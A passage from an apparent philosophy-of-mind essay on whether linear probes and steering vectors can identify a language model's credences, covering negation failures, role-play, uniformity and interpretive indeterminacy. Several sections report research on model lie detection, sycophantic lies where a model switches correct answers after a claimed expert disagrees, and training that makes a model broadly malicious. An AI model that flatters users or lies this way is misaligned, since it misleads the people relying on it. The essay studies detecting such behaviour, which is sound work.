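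The proof is sound when such a v exists, but the three assumptions don't guarantee one. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 entries in each activation could, in principle, respond to every possible change. The same v must also be ineffective for every prompt. If one prompt's output depends only on the first entry and another's only on the second, each has a vector with no effect, but no nonzero vector is without effect on both. (Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that we can transform the activations and compensate in the next layer. They acknowledge that this changes the network's weights, so it isn't a way of steering the same network with a different vector.)

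They steered Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with a vector for a trait, such as formality or truthfulness, then added a random vector at right angles to it and compared the resulting text. The scores differed little in most conditions, but for truthfulness the difference on ordinary prompts was about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to a noisier classifier.

The logits are less favourable evidence. In Qwen, steering for truthfulness moved the logits a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. A vector with no effect would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the original, so the replacement is a change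 √2 times as long as the perpendicular vector. Even if every direction affected the output equally, we would expect the perpendicular vector to have about 1/√2 = 0.71 times the effect of the replacement. The measured ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama, so in Llama the perpendicular vectors may have had somewhat less effect than their length would suggest.

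Venkatesh and Kurapath also found that the activations of 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 dimensions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. This doesn't show that the remaining dimensions have no effect, since a rare change along one of them might still have a large effect. They concede that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

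A separate experiment from 2024 started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B write computer code, then searched for other vectors that produced similar activations eight layers later. Each new vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them also made the model write code. They had to be about three times as long as the original, roughly 20 against 7, and those tested at the original length did not make the model write code.

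All 800 vectors could still work by making the same small change along a single direction, provided that the rest of each vector did little. They would be inefficient ways of making that change and would need to be long. The squares of any direction's cosines with 800 perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so on average each vector can have a cosine of at most about 1/√800 = 0.035 with it. With that cosine, a vector of length 20 would extend 0.7 along the direction, as far as the original vector would with a cosine of 0.1. We can't tell from the experiment whether the network ever produces such activations by itself.

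Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions that would make a steering vector unique up to its scale, though they didn't test whether any of them recovers one in practice:

- Independence: the traits vary independently and don't follow a bell curve. This is unpromising for truth, which is closely correlated with common belief.
- Sparsity: the true vector has few nonzero entries. This depends on the axes, which the network's function often leaves open.
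- Several environments: the trait stays the same across prompts, models or layers while accidental correlations change.
- Consistency across layers: the vector in each layer has a known relation to the vector in the one before.

The third condition seems the most useful for credence, because we can choose tasks in which truth and its rivals should have different effects.

### Goals and acceptance

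The difficulty behind Lewis's perverse interpretations, in which strange desires compensate for strange beliefs, remains when we intervene on a model. An intervention that makes a model say the shop is closed has lowered its credence that the shop is open if the model aims to inform us, but raised it if the model aims to mislead us. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this problem, noting that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker but that the two use them differently.

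Testing more tasks makes some of these alternatives less plausible. Suppose we lower the value of "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the direction, and the model stops recommending umbrellas, stops packing them for wet places and predicts that someone with an umbrella will get soaked. The simplest explanation is that its credence in the claim fell. A rival interpretation is that its credence rose and it wants to give bad advice, pack badly and make false predictions. Each additional task narrows the range of goals compatible with the rival interpretation, but a general desire to get everything wrong would fit every task.

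Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a different objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a proposition as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence throughout a trial and build every argument on it while privately doubting it. Acceptance has to be fairly coherent, can occur in every domain and guides behaviour, so a direction could pass the tests of coherence, uniformity and use and still track what the model accepts rather than what it believes.

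Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can depend on the stakes. Suppose a model has good evidence that a bridge is open, and must plan a route either for a picnic or for an ambulance:

| | Picnic | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the bridge is open | 0.9 | 0.9 |
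| Does the plan rely on the bridge? | Yes | No |

A direction that gives about the same reading in both cases is a better candidate for credence than one whose reading falls sharply for the ambulance. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to make such distinctions, and that designing suitable datasets would be a research task in itself. This is partly why they want interpretability research to begin with behaviour.

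They are right about probes trained on lists of true and false statements, because the stakes don't vary in such lists. But testing the bridge case requires only changing the prompt and using the same probe, so the problem is more with the data researchers have collected than with looking inside the model. A harder problem is that some philosophers think human beliefs are fragmented, with different beliefs active in different contexts. If so, a change in the probe's reading between the picnic and the ambulance wouldn't prove that the direction tracks acceptance.

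### What varied interventions can exclude

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a statement's activations don't depend on the question that follows it. We can therefore make a single change to those activations and then ask several questions.

Suppose the first entry of an activation stores truth and the second stores a tendency to answer "Yes". When the question is "Is that true?", the network might add 2 to its preference for "Yes" for each unit of the first entry and 1 for each unit of the second, so its reading vector is (2, 1). For "Is that false?", the vector would be (−2, 1). Moving along (0, 1) pushes both answers towards "Yes", which exposes it as a direction for assent. Moving along (1, 0) pushes the answers in opposite directions, as a change in credence should. Half the difference between the two reading vectors is (2, 0), which isolates truth. Other pairs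 of tasks could separate truth from other rivals:

| Test | Rival that it counts against |
|---|---|
| Shift the activation and ask whether the statement is true | A feature that correlates with truth but that the model doesn't use |
| Ask whether the statement is false | A tendency to answer "Yes" |
| Ask what follows from the statement | A state that only prepares the word "TRUE" |
| Give the model a choice that depends on the statement | A state that affects assertions but not decisions |
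| Ask what most people believe about it | A representation of common belief |
| Change the stakes but not the evidence | Acceptance |

The fifth test needs care because changing a model's credence may also change its estimate of what other people believe. To separate the two, we could first tell the model that most people are mistaken about the subject. A shift in credence should then change the model's own choices but not its report of popular opinion, and a shift in its estimate of popular opinion should do the reverse. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that their experiments can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

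No experiment described here runs all six tests on the same directions. A direction that passed them all would be a much better candidate for the credence than one that only satisfied CCS. The pleasantness direction that Schouten and Bloem found on COPA would probably fail the second or third test. The tests would not distinguish between vectors that have the same effect in every task, but these would be interchangeable ways of changing one quantity. The tests also would not rule out the interpretation on which the model has the opposite credences and wants everything to go wrong, since it predicts the same result in every row.

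## Accuracy and stability across topics and characters

Interventions alone could not rule out the interpretation on which a model has the opposite credences and wants everything to go wrong. A charitable interpreter rejects it because it makes the model mistaken about nearly everything. Herrmann and Levinstein propose a similar test, accuracy, under which a direction should score true statements high and false ones low on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. They also require uniformity, meaning that the same way of reading the direction should work for every subject. Without uniformity, the accuracy test would rule out little, because an interpreter who took "Evet" to mean "yes" in talk about the weather and "no" in talk about animals could make almost any speaker look well informed.

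### Truth or reasonableness

Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is largely right about the world, while Lewis's assumes that she is reasonable given her evidence. Suppose a woman has lived since childhood with a clock that runs an hour fast, and says a certain word whenever it shows twelve. If we assume that she is right about the time, the word means "eleven o'clock". Lewis would let us translate it as "noon" and credit her with a mistake, since we would have made the same mistake with that clock. (Davidson could accept this translation too, if it made better sense of everything else she says.)

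Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness may be a more appealing standard than accuracy philosophically. Researchers control a model's training text and prompts, so they could deceive it thoroughly, and even a model that reasoned well would then have many false beliefs. They choose accuracy anyway, partly because it is easier to check, since nobody knows which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet. They also want beliefs to explain why models perform well, and they argue that true beliefs lead to success where merely reasonable ones may not. This second argument is weaker for a model trained to predict text. To continue a horoscope, the model has to predict what astrologers write, and whether their claims are true makes little difference.

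The test applies only to questions about settled facts that researchers know and expect the model to know. Similarly, someone learning a foreign language from its speakers starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. This restriction excludes most of philosophy and economics and all predictions.

Herrmann and Levinstein measure the accuracy of credences with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which people minimize their expected penalty only by reporting their actual credence. The Brier score, for example, is the squared distance between the reported number and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false. Someone with credence 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 for reporting 0.8, and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for reporting 1. The CCS loss is not strictly proper because it rewards certainty.

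### What a labelled test set cannot separate

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. (These probes were small neural networks, so they were more flexible than a single direction.) Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them for the model LLaMA 30B and got between 69% and 88% of the verdicts right on these six subjects. They then added the word "not" to some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

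| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes in the last column did little better than guessing, even though they had trained on the original version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies. The probes in the middle column scored below 50%, so they were partly reversed. A probe that got 82% of the original statements right and completely ignored "not" would score 18% on the negations.

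Levinstein and Herrmann explain the failure by noting that a probe trained on labels learns to predict the labels. It can do this by tracking truth or any other property that coincides with truth on the training statements. Their examples include being true and containing no negation, being true and easy to verify online, being true or asserted in textbooks, and being accepted by scientists.

Adding negated statements to the set rules out the possibility involving negation. The others are harder to rule out. To separate truth from "true and verifiable", we need true statements that nobody can verify, and we can't label those. Separating truth from what scientists accept requires statements that we know scientists are wrong about.

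Truth and common belief are easier to separate in arithmetic. Probably nobody has ever believed that 4,817 × 7,263 = 34,985,871, but a calculator confirms it. However, accuracy is a fair test only on facts that the model knows. We therefore need facts that we can check, that the model knows and that most people don't, and there may not be many of them.

### Whether one direction serves every topic

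Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation of the negation failure in 2024. As Poulis and colleagues describe it, truth occupies two dimensions. One direction separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", and another gives the opposite verdict on sentences that do. In a toy version, these are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Sentence | Activation | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) | Along (1, 1) |
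|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

All three directions classify every affirmative sentence correctly, so a test set without negations can't distinguish them. On the negated sentences, (1, 0) is still always right, (0, 1) is always wrong, and (1, 1) doesn't separate true sentences from false ones.

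Poulis and colleagues looked for the two directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 9%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction accounted for more after that. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, and that probes in early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is negated. Their description of the early probes can't be quite right, because a direction that recorded only the presence of "not" would do no better than chance on either affirmative or negated sentences, whereas these probes were almost perfect on one kind and almost perfectly reversed on the other. They seem to track whether the sentence would be true without its "not",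 as (0, 1) does in the table. If so, we should look in later layers for the model's credence in the whole sentence.

Opposite comparisons cause similar trouble. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. When both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the wording classifier was always wrong, and the probes were right 7% of the time for the 13B model and 55% for the 70B model. But probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified 97% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, while the wording classifier got 49% right. A direction learned from comparing numbers would not obviously work on vocabulary unless it tracked something like truth, so this result is good evidence for a fairly uniform direction.

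Ying and colleagues tested uniformity more broadly on Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely detected sycophantic lies (AUC about 0.55). In these lies, the model answered a science question, then switched answers when asked again after a user who claimed expertise had endorsed a different one. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot may be partly responsible. Probes trained on all the kinds except ethical truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy before that training and 0.62 after it.

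Probes trained on different topics often point in different directions, but this alone is weak evidence against uniformity. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, yet they nearly always agree, because activations hardly vary along the second coordinate, the only one on which the probes differ. Weighting each coordinate by its variance raises the cosine to 0.96. Ying and colleagues found that a similarly weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

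Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one, including sycophancy. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single subject fails to find it. But training on several subjects can produce a direction that works for all of them even if the network has no general truth direction. Suppose true statements about cities lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true statements about plants lie at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1, although the network represents truth along a different direction for each subject. A better test would leave one subject out of the training and check whether the direction still works on it. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a mixture of this kind.

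One of their datasets raises a further doubt. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements break the instruction and are labeled as lies. A direction that tracked truth would get these labels backwards, but the joint probe got them mostly right, so it must have placed false statements here at the end where it usually placed true ones. It may therefore track whether a statement fits the situation, which would make it a poor candidate for credence.

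Truth directions also do worse on harder questions. Poulis and colleagues started with statements like "The city of Boston is in the United States" and worked up to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Directions for the simple statements worked on negations and on statements joined by "and". With lists of three or more cities, even probes trained on those lists did much worse, reaching an AUC of about 0.75 with five. Poulis and colleagues take this to be a limit on truth directions, but leave comparing the probes with the model's own performance to later work. If a model can't count the German cities by the end of the sentence, its credence should be near one half, and a probe that fails to separate true from false statements may be measuring that credence correctly.

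Asking "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the direction considerably, although differently worded requests to judge a statement gave similar directions. With the request, probes trained on arithmetic classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly. One possible reason is that a network doesn't always assess whether the statements it processes are true. Uniformity might then hold only for statements that the model is judging.

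In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) question whether truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction. They gave 16 models true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often classified the statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained a separate probe for each of the three kinds of statement, and the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites.

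This result is compatible with a single direction for credence. Suppose the first coordinate represents credence and the second represents whether the subject is familiar, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). The direction that separates the true statements from the rest by the widest margin is (2, 1), and the corresponding direction for the false statements is (−2, 1). The cosine between these directions is −0.6, not −1, even though credence lies along one axis. A confident verdict on an invented city is also not always a mistake. Most pairings of a city with a country are false, so a sensible guesser would give "Staakess is located in Marbate" a low credence. The experiment is better evidence that networks encode familiarity as well as truth, and that a probe can confuse the two.

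The effect of relabelling invented statements varies by topic. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained a probe after moving these statements from the "not true" class to the "true" class. This changed 4.8% of the probe's classifications for city locations, 12.2% for medicine uses and 40.6% for word definitions. Moving statements about well-known fictional things changed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues describe the changes as weaknesses in the models' representation of truth, although the models and their activations stayed the same. For word definitions at least, the direction depends heavily on how the researcher labels invented statements.

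### Many believers in one network

A direction could be accurate and uniform and still represent the opinions of someone other than the model. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the beliefs of the people whose text a network predicts may be as coherent as its own. Most people are also right about most everyday things. Suppose a model's credences and its picture of a geologist's opinions differ on 3 statements out of 1,000. Accuracy can't distinguish them unless the test set contains one of the 3. The principle of charity can't either, because it favors interpretations that make beliefs mostly true and coherent, and both the model's credences and the geologist's opinions fit that description.

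Farquhar and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a capable agent considers what would follow if it were wrong about p. It might then represent a copy of itself that differs only about p. If p is the proposition we want to test, no test on other statements will distinguish the agent from the copy. They find it moderately plausible that a network stores its own knowledge differently from that of the characters it represents, but they couldn't think of a property that would identify the network's own knowledge. If a model is only a series of characters, there may be no such difference.

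Recent experiments have used role-play to test whether probes follow the character's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They placed the character's answer and the correct answer after the same instruction to play the character, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed this test.

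They built three further tests to find out why. In the first, a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to say so. In the second, the false answer is more probable than the true one. In the third, the correct answer breaks an instruction about brackets. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. They then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, with some answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. So the network contains a direction that separates the truth from what Nora believes, although probes trained on ordinary datasets often find a different one.

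Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared falsehoods a historical figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an aether, with falsehoods the figure would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a historical figure made it claim that identity 98% of the time, but raised the probe's score for falsehoods of the period by only 0.05. A more thorough kind of character training raised that score by 0.124. Training that makes a model broadly malicious raised the score for false statements about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, by 0.28.

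Most role-play therefore seems to leave this direction nearly unchanged. However, the old falsehoods averaged 0.43 after the first kind of training, so they apparently scored about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something like how likely a statement is to appear in text, and the earlier score is some evidence that they do.

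Lampinen and colleagues found much larger swings. In a conversation where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings along a factuality direction flipped as the model took each side. They attribute this to role-play rather than to a change in what the model knows. Role-play may affect readings on settled facts less than readings on a question with no agreed answer. Either way, a direction whose readings change with the role more plausibly represents the character's opinion than the model's.

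### Persistence as a remedy

We could therefore require a direction to give the same reading whichever character the model is speaking as. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They used 96 models like those in EleutherAI's paraphrase experiment, which answer truthfully for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. In addition problems, Bob's answer is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so his answer to 21 + 34 is 65. In their main test, they again trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

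The best method predicted the truth with an average AUC of 0.79. A probe for Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The method recovered (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or about three quarters, of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The models evidently retained information about the right answer while giving the wrong one.

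The remedy is less reliable than these averages suggest. In later layers, probes sometimes switched to tracking what the model was about to say. On Mistral 7B, the share of the difference that CCS recovered fell from 67% to zero when the researchers mixed ten or more prompt styles, although ending every prompt with the same question restored most of it. On two of the twelve datasets, the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was almost no difference to recover.

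A more basic problem is that Bob's answers persist too. Probes trained on Bob's labels didn't switch to the model's output when the prompt named Alice. Mallen and colleagues count this as further evidence of knowledge that doesn't depend on context, but it means two conflicting directions can both pass the persistence test. This isn't surprising, because several of Bob's rules use simple features of the question, such as whether a sentence contains a word like "not", and a network might well register these whoever is speaking.

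The experiment also does not separate the model's credence from Alice's opinion. Alice is always right, so a direction for "what Alice would say" would have scored just as well under Bob's name. Bob is a very limited character, since each model learned one rule for one task, whereas the simulated believers that worry Farquhar and colleagues have coherent opinions about everything.

### When the model is wrong

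Accuracy is least helpful where the model's credence differs from both the truth and the researcher's opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is usually wrong, and then predicting the opposite. If the uncle is wrong about 80% of stocks, the reversed forecasts are right about 80% of the time, so an interpreter who chose the most accurate reading of the uncle would take him to believe the opposite of what he does. We can tell that this reading is wrong because he buys stocks according to his own forecasts. A labelled probe can go wrong in the same way if the network contains better information than it uses.

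The labels contain mistakes. One statement in Azaria and Mitchell's set is that humans have five senses, which is debatable at best. Suppose 4 of 100 labels are wrong. A direction for what textbooks say might agree with all 100 labels, one for the truth would agree with 96, and one for the model's credence might agree with 90. If we choose the most accurate direction, we get the one for what textbooks say, because accuracy is measured against labels that record the interpreter's opinion.

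Choosing the questions more carefully can hide the problem. von Klinski and colleagues want to recover the model's "default belief", which they define as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They discard every question the assistant gets wrong, because they want to test for knowledge the model has demonstrated. On the remaining questions, the default belief, the truth and the label are always the same, so we can't tell from a probe's success which of the three it has found. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note a related problem with "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can label it false from a map, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may have no belief either way.

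Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for reasonable accuracy, and they hope to move on to systematically false beliefs once a method works for true ones. Lewis's version of charity suggests looking for such beliefs among the misconceptions that most of the training text repeats, since a reasonable reader of that text would share them. If a model repeats such a misconception and also relies on it in its plans and predictions, a direction for its credence should score the misconception high. A direction that scores it low is probably tracking something else, however accurate it is.

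## What can be said when several directions remain

Suppose a researcher has applied all these tests and three directions remain. They may be three ways of measuring one quantity, which is no problem. If they give different results for some statements, the researcher could report only the results they share, deny that the model has a definite credence in the other statements, pick the most useful direction, or stop expecting a direction to identify the model's credence.

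### When the difference is only a difference of scale

Davidson compared rival interpretations of a speaker to temperature scales, and in *Indeterminism and Antirealism* (1997) he makes the same comparison with weight. An 8-pound box weighs about 3.6 kilograms, and if it weighs twice as much as another box in pounds, it weighs twice as much in kilograms. We use the numbers, which aren't part of the box, to keep track of relations among objects, and many sets of numbers do this equally well.

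Scales are harmless because we can convert between them. For temperature, the rule is F = 1.8C + 32. For two directions with scores s₁ and s₂, we would need a function g such that, for every statement x,

s₂(x) = g(s₁(x)).

The function g that converts one direction's scores into the other's may depend only on the score. If it could also depend on the statement, a long enough table would convert any direction into any other. It must also be increasing, so that both directions rank statements in the same order. If both directions satisfy the negation law, then g(1 − p) = 1 − g(p), so a score of one half stays at one half. Together, these conditions mean that the two directions give the same verdict on every statement, so a conversion rule can exist only between functionally equivalent directions.

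However, functionally equivalent directions can be interchangeable as classifiers without being interchangeable as measures of credence. Suppose one direction gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.95. Both directions classify the statements as true, but they rank them in opposite orders, so no increasing function turns one pair of values into the other.

If a direction swaps true and false, its scores can be converted to the original's with g(p) = 1 − p, but this function is decreasing. Anders Celsius's original temperature scale was also reversed, with water freezing at 100 and boiling at 0, and anyone who knew this could read it correctly. Similarly, the swapped direction is harmless if we read its scores as degrees of disbelief, because its verdicts then match the original's.

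Researchers could look for a conversion rule by comparing how two directions rank new statements. Any two good truth directions will rank true statements above false ones, so the evidence comes from the order within each group. With five true and five false statements, two directions whose orders within the groups are unrelated have a 1 in 14,400 (5! × 5!) chance of producing the same ranking, so a match would be convincing.

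But a conversion rule would show only that two directions measure the same thing, which might not be credence. If no rule exists, the comparison with scales no longer applies. Two thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between because the liquids expand differently, and that disagreement is more than a difference of notation. We can find out which thermometer is more accurate because we have an independent account of temperature in terms of the motion of molecules, but we have no comparable account of credence.

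### Reporting only what the directions agree on

If the directions do disagree, we can call a report of the model's beliefs determinate only where all the admissible directions agree, meaning all those that pass the tests we accept. Here are three such directions and four statements, with invented scores:

| Statement | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Agreed verdict | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
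| Paris is in France | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.92–0.97 |
| Penguins can fly | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | No | 0.04–0.10 |
| Most people won't benefit from multivitamins | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | None | 0.35–0.80 |
| Keynesian economics is broadly correct | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | None | 0.20–0.60 |

On this view, the model believes that Paris is in France, but it is neither true nor false that the model believes Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Some philosophers treat vague words in the same way. A man with no hair is bald by any reasonable standard, but a man with thinning hair is bald by some reasonable standards and not by others. This approach is attractive because it keeps everything the directions have in common and doesn't require an arbitrary choice between them.

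The directions agree on more than the last two columns. Every direction assigns a higher credence to the statement about multivitamins than to the one about Keynesian economics, so the model is determinately more confident of the first, even though the two ranges overlap. The ranges alone would leave open a credence of 0.4 in the first and 0.5 in the second, which no direction assigns.

We also have to use one direction at a time. Direction 1 gives the statement about multivitamins 0.80, and direction 2 gives its negation 0.65. These sum to 1.45 instead of 1, though each direction is coherent by itself. Davidson warns interpreters against the same mistake, because using one method for one sentence and another for the next destroys the logical relations between them.

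A wide range of scores is different from a middling credence. If a model is quite unsure about multivitamins, every direction should score the statement near 0.5. In the table, the model may be fairly confident, but some directions indicate that it believes the statement and others that it disbelieves it. Averaging the scores gives 0.57, which hides this conflict.

The directions agree about Paris and penguins because the accuracy test removed any that didn't. Herrmann and Levinstein list the statements about multivitamins and Keynesian economics among those that can't be used in that test, although we would like to know what credence models give them. The remaining directions may therefore disagree on these statements. If they did agree on a contested statement, that would be informative, though less so if we had found them all with the same training examples.

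The results also depend on which directions we admit. Adding a direction can widen the ranges but never narrow them. A single reversed direction that scored "Paris is in France" at 0.03 would stretch the first range to 0.03–0.97 and remove the agreed verdict. Stricter tests would narrow the ranges, but if we tightened the tests just to get an answer, we would be inventing the precision.

### No fact, or a pattern that predicts well

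Quine would go further and say that there may be no fact about the model's credence on the disputed statements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that physical facts must determine the answer to any question that has one, as the average kinetic energy of an object's molecules determines its temperature. If nothing about the network favoured direction 1 over direction 2, no further fact could make 0.80 rather than 0.35 the model's credence about multivitamins. This view has the advantage of not assuming a hidden fact that makes no difference to anything the network does.

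It is hard to find a case where the physical facts really leave the matter open. Suppose the network uses direction 1 when it answers questions and direction 2 when it chooses actions. We would know what each direction does, and the only open question would be which role counts as believing. That question is about our concept of belief, and we might well decide that the concept is too crude for this network. It would still be a definite fact that the network answers as if its credence were 0.80 and acts as if it were 0.35.

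Daniel Dennett offers a less drastic view. In *True Believers*, he contrasts two ways of thinking about belief. On one, having a belief is like being infected with a virus, an internal matter of fact about which observers can make good guesses. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. His own view combines elements of both. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he holds that when we interpret people in terms of beliefs and desires, we pick out a real pattern in their actions that a purely scientific description would miss.

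As Davidson summarises the view, these patterns reduce a very complicated physical situation to something we can grasp and use for rough predictions. Observers may see different patterns in the same behaviour, and each pattern may be better for predicting some things. Suppose that readings along direction 1 correctly predict 95% of a model's answers and 70% of its actions, while readings along direction 2 predict 80% of its answers and 90% of its actions. If answers and actions matter equally, direction 2 is better, with an average of 85% against 82.5% for direction 1. If answers matter three times as much, direction 1 is better, with a weighted average of 88.75% against 82.5% for direction 2. On Dennett's view, both patterns are real, and nothing determines which represents what the model really believes.

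Davidson objects that differences in prediction don't show this. We can't predict actions from beliefs without a theory of how beliefs lead to action, and different theories give different predictions from the same beliefs. Direction 1 might predict actions much better if we also assumed that the model acts cautiously. Davidson also points out that beliefs cause things, whereas patterns, like numbers, are abstract and cause nothing. If having a belief consists in having a certain pattern, and a person really has that pattern, then the belief is as real as anything else.

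This seems right, but we still need to know which patterns qualify. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, complains that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for its job, and that Dennett avoids explaining how beliefs relate to the physical levels below them. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, illustrates the danger with a mind-reader who knows German. The mind-reader could combine a person's reactions to various sequences of letters to find a pattern in the person's brain that occurs whenever they see a German verb, even if the person can't recognise one. The knowledge of German would belong to the mind-reader. Goedecke recommends distrusting any pattern until we have strengthened or weakened it and seen what happens to the model's behaviour. Researchers can do this with a direction, so Engel's complaint is easier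 to answer for a network than for a person.

### Letting usefulness decide

In the example with answers and actions, the choice between directions depended on what we wanted to predict. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the choice is partly practical, since they judge a candidate both by how well it plays the role of belief in the model and by how useful it is to us. A representation could play that role well and still fall short of their standard because nobody could measure or interpret it.

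Uniformity is the most openly practical of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. A network might keep track of truth in one place for geography and another for arithmetic. They would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had one belief-like representation covering both subjects. If we later learned where to look for each kind of statement, the same network could meet the condition. For example, if it evaluated "A and B" in a later layer than A or B alone, a method that allowed for this could be highly uniform even though it read different statements in different layers.

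The best argument for including usefulness is that we attribute beliefs in order to explain and predict. If two directions do equally well on every other test and we can convert between their readings, we lose nothing by choosing the one that works on more subjects, just as engineers lose nothing by choosing convenient units. But suppose we can't convert between them, and one team uses direction 1 to check a model's medical advice while another uses direction 2 to monitor its actions. If the teams report credences of 0.80 and 0.35 in the same statement about multivitamins, their different purposes explain why they chose different directions, but not how both numbers could be the model's credence.

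Usefulness also depends on the researcher's tools. A better probe could make a useless representation useful without any change to the model. It would be odd if a better probe could also give the model a belief, but it could sensibly change whether attributing beliefs to the model helps us. Herrmann and Levinstein often state their conclusions in terms of helpfulness. If nothing in a model meets their conditions, they say, describing it as having beliefs would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful. On this reading their position is easy to defend, but a direction's usefulness is then only a reason to measure it, not evidence that it is the credence.

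### Starting from behaviour

Perhaps no single direction carries the model's beliefs. Davidson argues that having a belief is being in a state, and that this requires nothing to exist except the believer. Chalmers thinks a system can have beliefs and desires even if its architecture has no separate parts for them. If they are right, a search for the right direction could fail even if the model has definite beliefs.

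Friedman and Duede therefore want interpretation to start with what models do across many settings. They borrow the idea from neuroscientists who criticised their own field for studying circuits before behaviour. Someone who had only an ostrich feather to examine, for example, would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. In another example, researchers had studied how fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When the researchers applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

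For a language model, Friedman and Duede take the relevant setting to be a conversation. Researchers can vary four aspects of it:

- the model's weights and standing instructions
- the kind of prompt, such as a request for information or an attempt to persuade
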